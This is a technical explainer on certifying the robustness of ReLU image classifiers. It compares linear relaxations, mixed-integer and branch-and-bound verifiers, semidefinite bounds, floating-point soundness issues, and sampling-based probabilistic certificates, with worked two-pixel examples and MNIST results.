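Choosing better slopes for the lower lines doesn't improve the bound in the original example, because that bound uses no lower lines. The upper lines can't be improved either, because the intervals are already exact and no straight line above the ReLU lies below the chord. Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly, α-CROWN and the linear program therefore all give 2/3.

At the image (r, 0), where the margin is lowest, both units have an input and an output of r. The chord has a height of 1.5r there, so each unit adds an error of 0.5r. The two errors add up to r, which accounts for all of the remaining difference between 2 − 3r and 2 − 2r.

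In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of such error. Geometric loss occurs when a method replaces the set of input values that the units can actually have with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss occurs when the lines are not the best possible for that set. They show that α-CROWN has no functional loss, because its lines are as tight as a box of separate intervals allows.

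In the example, the pairs (z₁, z₂) that some image can produce form a diamond with corners at (2r, 0), (0, 2r), (−2r, 0) and (0, −2r). The box around it has twice the area. The chords must be valid throughout the box, including the corner (2r, 2r), which no image reaches. A bound that only has to hold on the diamond can be lower:

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ x₁ + r.

The two chords together give x₁ + 2r. The lower bound shows that the margin is at least 2 − 2r, which certifies the true radius of 1. All the loss in this example is therefore geometric, and bounding the two units together could avoid it. Chiu and colleagues cite several methods that do this for groups of units, and their own method keeps the slanted shape instead of enclosing it in a box.

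They mainly address the 2-norm, which measures straight-line distance, so the region around an image is a ball. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) gives this as the reason linear bounds tend to be loose for the 2-norm, although they work well for the infinity norm. For infinity-norm radii, the starting region is already a box, and the bounds start to loosen only when the weights mix the pixels.

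Complete verifiers remove the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. If a verifier fixes the signs of z₁ and z₂, no chords are left and the margin is linear in each of the four cases. Its minimum is 2 − 2r in three of them and 2 in the case where both units output zero, so the verifier certifies any radius below 1. Fixing only the sign of z₁ wouldn't help, because the bound for positive z₁ is still 2 − 3r.

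*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units. For ReLUs, U undecided units can produce up to 2^U cases, so twenty could require about a million. Xu and colleagues use α-CROWN to bound many cases in parallel on a graphics processor, and they stop splitting a case once its bound is positive. They found that linear bounds alone can't always complete the verification, because they do not detect combinations of signs that no image can produce. Their verifier calls a linear programming solver to rule these out, but only when the faster method stops making progress.

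### Why the loss grows with the radius

The gap between Fast-Lin's parallel lines measures how much error a unit can add. Its height is u|l|/(u + |l|) for an undecided unit and zero for a decided one. *BernBRS* (2026) proves that when the upper and lower lines share their slopes, the gap between the final upper and lower bounds is the sum, over all relaxed units, of the height of each unit's gap times the size of its coefficient in the backward pass. That proof concerns networks with polynomial units, but the same algebra applies to Fast-Lin. In the example, both gaps have height r and both coefficients have size 1, so the upper and lower bounds on g are 2r apart.

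A larger radius turns decided units into undecided ones. For example, suppose a first-layer unit has an input of −1 at the original image and weights with a 1-norm of 20. In a cube of radius r, its input ranges from −1 − 20r to −1 + 20r. Up to r = 0.05, the unit always outputs zero and adds no error. At r = 0.06, its input can reach 0.2, and the gap is 0.18 high. At r = 0.1, a radius two thirds larger, the gap is 0.75 high, about four times as high as at 0.06.

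The lower bound on the margin falls faster and faster as the cube grows, because each pixel can vary more, more units are undecided, and the units that were already undecided have larger gaps. Chiu and colleagues observe that splitting into cases can tighten the bounds a great deal at small radii but usually helps less at large ones, because the number of undecided units grows rapidly.

Units with smooth activation functions such as tanh are never decided in this sense. CROWN also encloses these functions between two lines. Where the function curves only one way over the interval, one line is a chord and the other is a tangent. If the interval includes zero, where the curvature of tanh changes sign, CROWN uses two tangents, each touching the curve on one side of zero and passing through its endpoint on the other. Straight lines can't match a curve exactly, so every tanh unit adds some error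 at any positive radius, although the error is small when the interval is short.

### Why the loss grows with width and depth

A wider network has more units that may be undecided, and each undecided unit adds a term to the gap. Interval bounds also get looser as the network widens, even when every unit is decided, because they lose the cancellations between units. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyses this effect in networks without ReLUs. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the exact half-widths of the outputs are |W₂W₁| times those of the inputs. Interval bound propagation uses |W₂||W₁| because it takes absolute values at each layer instead of after multiplying the matrices. In the example, x₂ reaches the margin with weight −1 through one unit and +1 through the other, which add up to 0 in the exact calculation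 but 2 in interval bound propagation.

In a network with random weights, each pixel affects each output through n hidden units, and each effect is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The sum of these n effects is typically around √n times the size of one effect, while the sum of their absolute values is around n times that size. Interval bounds are therefore too wide by a factor of about √n for each hidden layer. With 1,024 units per layer, they are roughly 30 times too wide after one hidden layer and several hundred times too wide after two. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness of the intervals at the start of training falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. They found similar behaviour in experiments with ReLU networks, and also found that training with interval bounds can make those bounds much tighter.

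Linear bounds keep these cancellations and are exact if every unit is decided. They get looser with depth, because errors in one layer widen the intervals in the next. Suppose the two-pixel network had a further hidden unit with input ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 1.2. At r = 0.5, the two ReLUs add up to at most 1, so the new unit always outputs zero. But the chords only give an upper bound of 1.5 on the sum. This bound allows the new unit's input to be as high as 0.3, so the method has to treat the unit as undecided. If the unit has a weight of −1 in the margin, this can lower the bound on the margin by up to 0.3. In a deep network, such errors can make more units in later layers appear undecided.

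Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin results fit this explanation. On MNIST networks labelled 2 × [1024], 3 × [1024] and 4 × [1024], the mean certified radius fell from 0.031 to 0.022 to 0.008. Their attacks on the same networks needed changes of between 0.13 and 0.15. An attack gives only an upper limit on the true radius, so the deeper networks may be somewhat less robust than these distances suggest. But the certified radius fell by almost three quarters while the attack distance hardly changed, which suggests that much of the fall comes from looser bounds.

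## How close do worst-case radii come to the true radius, and can they exceed it?

A certificate gives a lower bound on the true radius, and an attack gives an upper bound. For the 4 × [1024] network, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of about 0.008 and attacks needed changes of about 0.13, so the true average could lie almost anywhere in that sixteenfold range. A complete verifier can find the true radius if it has enough time.

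### Writing a network as a mixed-integer program

Tjeng and colleagues turn the search for a misclassified image into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Everything in the network is already linear except the ReLUs. For an undecided ReLU with input z between l and u and output y, the program adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

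y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and only undecided units need a switch.

The program can test one radius by searching the cube for a misclassified image. It can also treat the radius as a variable d, require |x_j − x̄_j| ≤ d for every pixel, and find the smallest d that allows a misclassified image. Solving this gives the true radius without bisection.

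If the switch may take any value from 0 to 1, the two upper limits on y meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where both equal u(z − l)/(u − l), the chord from the linear relaxation. All the error in that relaxation comes from allowing switches to take values strictly between 0 and 1.

### Branch and bound

A solver removes this error by using branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. It fixes one undecided unit at a time and splits a case further only if the lower bound on the margin, with the remaining undecided units relaxed, is still negative. If it finds a real image with a negative margin, it ends the whole search.

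The two-pixel network from the previous section has a true radius of 1, but linear bounds certify only 2/3. At r = 0.8, branch and bound proceeds as follows:

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No signs fixed | −0.4 | split on z₁ |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 0.4 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | −0.4 | split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 0.4 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 0.4 | proved |

This is no faster than checking all four sign combinations when there are two units, but with twenty undecided units, a case that passes after three splits eliminates 131,072 combinations at once.

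The running time depends heavily on the intervals from l to u. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with fast interval arithmetic, then solve a linear program only for units that remain undecided. On one convolutional MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they replaced each interval with a symmetric one from −M to M, where M is the larger of |l| and u, the average rose to 77 minutes.

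The time also depends on how the network was trained. That network had 4,804 ReLUs, but only 121 were undecided for a typical image because it had been trained to be easy to certify. A network of the same design trained on attacked images had 546 undecided ReLUs, and the average time rose to 136 seconds.

The verifier α,β-CROWN also branches on ReLUs, but it bounds each case with α-CROWN instead of a linear program. The β stands for multipliers that account for the fixed signs in those bounds. In a case where z ≤ 0, adding βz to the margin can't increase it for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. For example, 3 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ has a minimum of −1 in a cube of radius 1 around (0, 0). In the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, adding 2(x₁ + x₂) leaves the constant 3, so the bound rises from −1 to 3. The verifier searches for good values of β the same way it searches for slopes.

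According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes and, for smaller networks, can use a mixed-integer solver with intervals from α-CROWN. Cutting planes are inequalities that the real network always satisfies but the separate chords can violate, such as the joint bound ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ x₁ + r for the two-pixel network.

### Early comparisons with exact radii

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with Reluplex, a complete verifier from 2017 that splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. They could run Reluplex only on two tiny MNIST networks. For each of 100 test images, they measured the radius against three other classes: the runner-up, a random class and the class with the lowest network score.

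| Network | Rival | Fast-Lin radius | Exact radius | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × [20] | runner-up | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| 2 × [20] | random | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 2 × [20] | least likely | 0.045 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| 3 × [20] | runner-up | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 3 × [20] | random | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 3 × [20] | least likely | 0.030 | 0.104 | 0.112 |

Weng and colleagues describe the exact radii as two to three times Fast-Lin's, although the ratio reached 3.4 for the least likely rival class on the larger network. The attack distances were 4% to 19% above the exact radii, much closer than the certified radii were. Solving linear programs for every unit raised the certified radii by no more than 8%.

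Fast-Lin took 3 to 7 milliseconds per image. Reluplex took 38 seconds to 6 minutes on the smaller network and 4.7 to 12.6 hours on the larger one, which has only one more layer of 20 units. Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Its results confirmed that the best fast certificates reached less than half the true radius on small, ordinarily trained networks, and the gap grew with depth.

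For networks with 1,024 units per layer, Weng and colleagues had only attack distances. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which usually found closer misclassified images than projected gradient descent did. Each number in parentheses is the attack distance divided by the Fast-Lin radius.

| Network | Runner-up | Random rival | Least likely rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × [1024] | 0.086 (3.8) | 0.129 (4.2) | 0.173 (4.5) |
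| 3 × [1024] | 0.104 (5.7) | 0.148 (6.7) | 0.178 (7.3) |
| 4 × [1024] | 0.086 (12) | 0.130 (16) | 0.168 (19) |

CROWN's larger radius for the 4 × [1024] network, 0.00997 against random rivals, is still only about one thirteenth of the attack distance. If attacks overestimated the true radius by no more than they did on the tiny networks, the true average would be at least 0.109, or 11 times CROWN's figure. Attacks may overestimate by more on larger networks, but it would have to be by far more to account for most of this gap.

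### The convex relaxation barrier

The methods described so far enclose each ReLU separately with straight lines. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, asked how large a radius any such method could certify. They proved that a family of methods that looks quite different, based on the dual of the optimisation problem, has the same limit, and then computed that limit for real networks.

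Linear programs that keep the chord and both lower lines for every undecided ReLU give the tightest interval these lines allow for each hidden unit, starting with the first layer. One more linear program is then solved for each rival class. α-CROWN can't pass the limit set by these programs, because their intervals are already the tightest that can be proved using straight lines drawn for each ReLU separately.

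These experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines, so Salman and colleagues measured radii for only ten images per network. In the selected MNIST results below, the fast method is closely related to Fast-Lin, and the attack is projected gradient descent.

| Network | Training | Fast method | Best linear relaxation | Attack distance | Attack ÷ best relaxation |
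|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | ordinary | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 1.8 |
| 9 hidden layers of 500 | ordinary | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 2.7 |
| Deep convolutional | ordinary | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.043 | 4.9 |
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | attacked images | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.081 | 1.9 |
| 9 hidden layers of 500 | attacked images | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.129 | 4.5 |
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | for certification | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.118 | 1.4 |

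For all the ordinarily and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the attack distances were about 1.5 to 5 times the best certified radii. The best relaxation improved on the fast method by 43% for the deep convolutional network and by less for the others in the table. Choosing better lines therefore can't close the gap, even with unlimited computing time.

Part of the gap could still have come from weak attacks. To check this, Salman and colleagues ran the mixed-integer verifier at fixed radii, with a limit of one hour per problem. For an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the verifier showed that between 4.18% and 5.78% of the test images were vulnerable at a radius of 0.03, counting those the network already misclassified. The best relaxation left 10.04% uncertified, so at least 4.26% of the images were safe but could not be certified by any method that bounds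 each ReLU separately. The attack had already found 4.17% of the test images to be vulnerable, almost all of those that the verifier found.

For an ordinarily trained network of the same size (only 200 hidden units), the corresponding shortfall at 0.03 was between 17% and 45% of the images. The exact figure is unknown because the complete verifier ran out of time on 28% of the test set.

A hardness result also gives reason to doubt that a fast method could always get close to the true radius. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a radius within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true one for every ReLU network, where n is the number of units. Their proof is for the 1-norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, so it doesn't settle the question for the infinity norm. It is also a worst-case result, and trained networks may be easier.

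### Semidefinite relaxation

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each ReLU separately. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, used a relaxation that takes account of how units depend on each other. It describes a ReLU by three conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

The last condition means that y is either 0 or z. The method treats the product of any two variables as a new variable, arranges these products in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted sum of the variables, computed from the matrix, must be at least zero. Actual products always satisfy this requirement, but so do some other numbers, so the result is still a relaxation. A solver can find its minimum efficiently.

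The two-pixel network shows what this gains. The condition y² = yz is the same as (y − z/2)² = z²/4. Adding it up over both units gives

(y₁ − z₁/2)² + (y₂ − z₂/2)² = (z₁² + z₂²)/4 = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 ≤ r².

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most r² have a sum of at most √2·r, so

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + √2·r = x₁ + √2·r ≤ 2.41r.

The margin is therefore at least 2 − 2.41r, which certifies a radius of 0.83, compared with 0.67 from the best linear relaxation and a true radius of 1. The improvement comes from using the fact that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same pixels. Separate intervals allow z₁² and z₂² to reach 4r² each, but their sum can never exceed 4r².

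A similar comparison is possible on a real MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units, which Tjeng et al. and Salman et al. both tested at a radius of 0.1. The best linear relaxation left 60.14% of the test images uncertified. An earlier semidefinite method by Raghunathan et al. left 34.77%, and the mixed-integer verifier, run with a time limit, left 30.81%. The semidefinite method certified 372 images on which the mixed-integer verifier timed out. But according to Tjeng et al., the network was trained using that semidefinite bound, so the method had an advantage it wouldn't have on an ordinary network.

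Salman and colleagues note that linear relaxation can give a tighter bound than semidefinite relaxation, for example when a layer has only one unit. The semidefinite relaxation's matrix also gets large quickly. For 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, it has 1,285 rows and about 1.65 million entries, and the solver has to keep it positive semidefinite.

### What current verifiers can close

The best tools in the 2025 verification competition had mostly converged on combining linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. It ran on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors and one graphics processor, and the time limits for the problems in each set totaled at most six hours.

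Linear bounds alone could not solve some of these problems. For the competition's CIFAR-100 problems, which use small colour photographs, the set's organisers removed every image that plain CROWN could certify and allowed 100 seconds for each of the rest. But the competition tests a network at radii chosen in advance, so its scores don't show how close a verifier can get to the true radius.

On ordinarily trained MNIST networks, the searches by Bosman and colleagues almost always came within 0.002 of the true radius, but they took thousands of processor hours. One of those networks, "relu_4_1024", has almost the same label as Weng and colleagues' 4 × [1024]. Its mean proved radius on training images was 0.073, about ten times the 0.007 that Fast-Lin certified against the runner-up class on 4 × [1024], and not far below the attack distance of 0.086. The comparison is rough because the two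 experiments used different images and possibly different weights, but it suggests that the old certificates were loose and the attacks were fairly accurate.

Complete verifiers still leave wide gaps for adversarially trained networks, and they can time out on most images even for a small network.

### Radii that are too large

In exact arithmetic, a correct worst-case method never certifies more than the true radius, but computers round their results. In single precision they keep 24 binary digits, so each operation can be off by about one part in 17 million. Rounding also makes a long sum depend on the order of its terms, which varies between processors. A verifier may therefore prove that a margin is positive in exact arithmetic while the real program computes a slightly negative one.

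Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took regions that a complete verifier could only just certify and found images inside them that the network misclassified when run.

Mixed-integer solvers add their own tolerance. Gurobi, the commercial solver that α,β-CROWN uses for some problems, represents whether a unit is on or off with a switch that should be 0 or 1, but by default it accepts values within 0.00001 of a whole number, so a unit that should output exactly zero can output a tiny positive amount.

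Kaulen and colleagues scored the tools in the 2025 competition twice because, due to rounding, some counterexamples made a network break its specification on one machine but not on another. Under the strict scoring, a counterexample counted only if the network broke the specification on the evaluation machine. The lenient scoring allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

| Verifier | Incorrect results, strict scoring | Incorrect results, lenient scoring |
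|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox is a special case because it can report that a network is safe from sampled inputs, without a proof. The other six tools gave 11,680 answers, of which 7 (0.06%) were incorrect under the strict scoring and 58 (0.5%) under the lenient one. All 51 additional errors were claims of safety that another tool's counterexample contradicted by a very small margin. These claims may have been correct for the ideal network, since the tolerance also accepts counterexamples that narrowly fail.

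These percentages could be too low, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two sets of problems in the competition address this by having known answers. Every problem in SoundnessBench has a counterexample that standard attacks struggle to find, so a tool that reports one as safe probably has a bug. The other set consists of 100 logic puzzles rewritten as ReLU networks.

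*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino et al., 2025) reports a higher error rate. It tested general-purpose program verifiers, which are meant to model rounding, on neural network code written in C. The tools solved about 11% of the problems correctly and gave wrong verdicts on about 3%. Because these tools and problems differ from those used to certify MNIST radii, the result doesn't mean that certified radii are 3% too large or that 3% of them are false.

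### How much do rounding errors matter?

For an ordinary network, rounding changes the radius very little. Suppose an image has a margin of 2.7 and a true radius of 0.05. The smallest margin in the cube then falls by an average of 54 per unit of radius. A verifier could require a margin of at least 0.0001 instead of zero, which is 100 times the competition's tolerance. If the margin falls at about the average rate near the end, this lowers the certified radius by 0.0001/54, or about 0.000002. A linear relaxation that certifies half the true radius lowers it by 0.025, more than 10,000 times as much. Even a bisection tolerance of 0.001 has a far larger effect than rounding.

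A mean radius from a correctly written verifier is therefore much more likely to be misleadingly small than misleadingly large. Rounding matters more for a guarantee about a single image, because a certificate at the edge of the safe region may be false.

Rounding can also matter a great deal if someone designs the network to mislead the verifier, as Jia and Rinard did in a second experiment. For example, a network could add one billion to a pixel's value and then subtract it again. In exact arithmetic this returns the original value, but single-precision numbers near one billion are 64 apart, so the result is zero for every pixel value. A verifier that ignores rounding would analyse the network as if it used the pixel, even though the pixel has no effect when the program runs.

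Some verifiers guard against this by widening their bounds to cover rounding errors. DeepPoly does this, and PyRAT's developers say their tool does too. Published attack distances offer a simpler check on any worst-case method. If a certified radius is clearly larger than the distance to a known misclassified image, for the same network, original image and rival class, the certificate is wrong.

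## How is a radius certified when the noise is random?

For uniform noise, a random-noise certificate means that the network misclassifies at most a share p of the cube's volume. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that computing this share exactly is #P-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, and even finding one solution can be intractable. Practical methods instead bound the share from the network's weights, test it with random samples, or divide the problem into pieces and add up the results.

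### A bound from the weights

PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, starts with the linear function that Fast-Lin or CROWN computes for the cube:

g(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in B(x̄, r).

Wherever the linear function is positive, so is the margin. For a noisy image X in the cube, this gives

P(g(X) ≤ 0) ≤ P(a·X + c ≤ 0).

The probability on the right involves no network, only a weighted sum of pixels. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, one can compute the distribution of the sum exactly by adding one pixel at a time (convolution). Weng and colleagues consider this practical only for small inputs. For images they use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded terms is likely to stray from its mean. Let μ = a·x̄ + c be the linear function's value at the original image. If μ is positive, then

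P(g(X) ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2r²‖a‖₂²)), where ‖a‖₂ = √(a₁² + … + a₇₈₄²).

PROVEN certifies the radius if the right-hand side is at most p, which is the same as requiring

μ ≥ r‖a‖₂ · √(2 ln(1/p)).

The worst-case condition is μ ≥ r‖a‖₁. An adversary can make every pixel lower the margin, while random changes largely cancel out. If all 784 coefficients have the same size, ‖a‖₁ is 28 times ‖a‖₂, but the factor √(2 ln(1/p)) for random noise is only 3.7 at p = 0.001.

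Suppose at r = 0.06 the linear function equals 0.5 at the original image and has 784 equal-sized coefficients with a 1-norm of 40. Its minimum in the cube is 0.5 − 0.06 × 40 = −1.9, so the worst-case certificate fails. The 2-norm is 40/28 = 1.43, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the failure probability to about 0.00000004.

Noise cancels much less with only two pixels. The two-pixel network from the earlier sections has the linear bound g(x) ≥ 2 − 2r − x₁, which certifies a worst-case radius of 0.667. Under uniform noise, x₁ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −r and r, so for radii between 2/3 and 2 the linear bound is negative with probability (3r − 2)/(2r). Setting this probability to 10% gives a radius of 0.714. Hoeffding's inequality gives only 0.482, below the worst-case radius. A worst-case certificate also covers random noise, so a program should report the larger of the two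 radii.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose partly because it uses little information about the noise. It has to hold for every independent distribution within the limits, including noise that moves each pixel by exactly r in a random direction. That noise has a standard deviation of r, while uniform noise has a standard deviation of r/√3. A weighted sum of many uniform pixels is close to a normal distribution, for which μ ≥ 1.8r‖a‖₂ would be enough at p = 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality requires 3.7r‖a‖₂, about twice as much.

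PROVEN also has a formula for Gaussian noise. A weighted sum of Gaussian pixels is itself Gaussian, even if neighbouring pixels change together, so the normal distribution gives the probability. But Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and the linear bound holds only inside the cube. Weng and colleagues limit each pixel's standard deviation to a third of the radius, which keeps any one pixel within range 99.7% of the time. If the pixels are independent, however, all 784 stay within range only 12% of the time (0.9973 to the power 784). The formula therefore applies the linear bound to many images outside the cube, where it is unproven. A strict certificate would have to count those images as possible failures. Limiting the standard deviation to a fifth of the radius would bring their share below 0.001.

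PROVEN needs almost no computation beyond the worst-case method it builds on, because that method already computes a and c. But it also inherits all the error in the linear function, and that error grows with the radius and the network's width and depth.

### A bound from samples

Anderson and Sojoudi use sampling instead of linear bounds. They draw N noisy images from the stated distribution, run the network on each and find the smallest margin. If that margin is zero or more, they certify the radius.

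They derive this test from an optimisation problem: find the largest t for which P(g(X) ≥ t) ≥ 1 − p. If t is at least zero, the network meets the guarantee. The probability makes the problem hard to solve, so they use the scenario approach, a technique from control theory that replaces a probabilistic constraint with one ordinary constraint per sample. The problem becomes finding the largest t that no sampled margin falls below, and the answer is the smallest sampled margin. A general theorem about such problems guarantees the result, except with probability β, if

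N ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/β) + 1).

For p = 0.001 and β = 0.00001, this requires 25,026 samples.

A more direct argument needs fewer than half as many. Suppose the network misclassifies more than a share p of the noisy images. Each sample then passes with a probability below 1 − p, and all N pass with a probability below (1 − p)^N. The certificate error is therefore at most β if

(1 − p)^N ≤ β.

For the same p and β, this zero-failure test needs 11,508 samples. The general theorem's larger sample count doesn't give a stronger guarantee. That theorem covers problems with any number of variables d, with d in place of the 1, and its simple formula is not the tightest possible for one variable. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) uses this generality to search also for a small region of class scores that contains nearly all the network's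 outputs. The test on the smallest margin is a special case of that optimisation.

Neither formula depends on the size of the network or the number of pixels in the image. Each sample is either right or wrong, so the number of errors has a binomial distribution that depends only on N and the true failure probability. A larger network only makes each sample slower to process. The test works for any noise distribution that one can sample from, and it doesn't require access to the weights.

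The same N samples can also test all nine rival classes at once. If an evaluator counts a sample as an error whenever any rival wins, the test limits the total failure probability to p, instead of the 9p that nine separate guarantees would allow.

### What a zero-failure test leaves unused

A network fails the test if it makes a single error, so it usually passes only if its true failure probability is far below p. With 11,508 samples, a network has an even chance of passing if it misclassifies about 0.00006 of the noisy images, which is about a seventeenth of the permitted 0.001. With 25,026 samples, the error rate that gives an even chance is about a thirty-sixth of the permitted rate.

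The two-pixel network illustrates the difference. Its exact failure probability at a radius r of 1 or more is (3r − 1)(r − 1)/(4r²), which reaches 10% at r = 1.224. A zero-failure test with p = 10% and β = 0.00001 needs 110 samples and has an even chance of passing at r = 1.01. That radius is well above PROVEN's 0.714 but much closer to the true worst-case radius of 1 than to 1.224.

A test that tolerates some errors would come closer. With 10,000 samples and the same β, an evaluator can accept up to 870 errors, and the test has an even chance of passing at about r = 1.19. The extra samples make the estimate of the failure probability more precise, so the test needs a smaller safety margin below the permitted 10%.

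Anderson and Sojoudi's certificates proved conservative in their own tests. At radii certified for p = 0.25, they tested five ReLU networks, each on more than 48,000 noisy versions of one image. The networks misclassified only 0.1% to 0.3% of these. The certification formula requires only 101 samples at p = 0.25, but all of them must pass.

They also compared their method with PROVEN on random linear classifiers. The linear bound equals the margin for these classifiers, so PROVEN's only looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality. At p = 0.001, the sampling method's average radii were 57% to 67% larger than PROVEN's. At p = 0.25, the advantage fell to 14% to 21%, because the sampling method's test requires 101 correct answers out of 101, which is very strict when the permitted failure rate is one in four.

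Radii computed from samples vary from run to run. Anderson and Sojoudi repeated each search on the linear classifiers 30 times. For the classifier with 500 inputs, the mean radius at p = 0.001 was 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. At p = 0.25, the mean was 0.89 and the standard deviation was about 0.12. A radius from a single run at a large p is therefore quite imprecise.

### Repeated tests

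The certificate error β applies to one test at one radius. Anderson and Sojoudi search for the largest radius by bisection, with fresh samples at each step, but give the result the same β as a single test. Each test could pass a radius that is too large by chance, so the probability of at least one wrong pass in k tests can be as high as kβ. For 12 tests with β = 0.00001, that is 0.00012.

The correction adds relatively few samples because the number needed depends on the logarithm of β. Running each of 12 tests with an error of β/12 keeps the total at β. This raises the number of samples per step by about a fifth, from 11,508 to 13,991 for the zero-failure test and from 25,026 to 29,996 for Anderson and Sojoudi's formula. If an evaluator publishes radii for ten images and wants all ten to be correct with probability 1 − β, the correction has to cover all 120 tests.

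Alternatively, the evaluator can search for a promising radius with small, rough tests, then run one full test at that radius on fresh samples to certify it. The original β applies to this final test, provided that the evaluator doesn't repeat it until it passes. Trying again at a smaller radius counts as another test.

### Samples inside a linear bound

Sampling can also tighten the linear bounds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) runs random images through the network and records the range of each hidden unit. These ranges are narrower than the intervals that linear bounds can prove, so the chords drawn over them are lower and the final bound is tighter. On MNIST and CIFAR images, the certified radii were up to 3.31 times as large as those of related probabilistic methods, including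 PROVEN, at a stated confidence of at least 99%.

The statistics are closely related to the zero-failure test. A 1942 result by Wilks gives an upper bound on the share of future samples that will fall outside the recorded range, but not on how far outside they may fall. Marzari and colleagues therefore add bounds from extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest observed values to larger ones.

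In 784 dimensions, this extrapolation has to cover a large gap. If a first-layer unit gives all pixels weights of the same size, the largest input it can receive anywhere in the cube is 48 standard deviations from the centre. Ten thousand uniform samples will typically reach about four, so the sampled range would be less than a tenth as wide as the true one. It seems safer to treat the resulting radii as evidence about random noise than as worst-case radii that hold with 99% confidence.

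### Splitting the cube into boxes

Branch and bound can calculate a failure probability without any certificate error. Boetius and colleagues' algorithm, PV, divides the cube into boxes and computes bounds on the margin in each one. Every image in a box is safe if the lower bound is zero or more, and misclassified if the upper bound is negative. PV adds the probabilities of the safe boxes to get a lower bound on the chance of a correct answer, and subtracts those of the misclassified boxes from 1 to get an upper bound. It then cuts the most probable undecided boxes in two and repeats until these bounds show whether the chance of a correct answer is high enough to certify the radius.

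For the two-pixel network at r = 1.1, two cuts are enough to prove that three quarters of the square is classified correctly. The first cut is at x₁ = 0, and linear bounds prove a margin of at least 0.53 in the left half. The second cut, at x₁ = 0.55, divides the right half into two quarters, and the bounds prove a margin of at least 0.02 in one of them. The other quarter contains all the misclassified images, which make up 4.75% of the square. To certify p = 10%, the algorithm has to keep cutting this quarter until the undecided and misclassified boxes make up no more than a tenth of the square.

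Boetius and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually reaches the right answer under two mild conditions: ties must have probability zero, and the true probability must not equal the threshold. On images, this can take a very long time. Halving the range of every pixel once would produce 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236. After 20 successive cuts, at least 764 pixels still have their full range in the smallest box, so its bounds may hardly improve.

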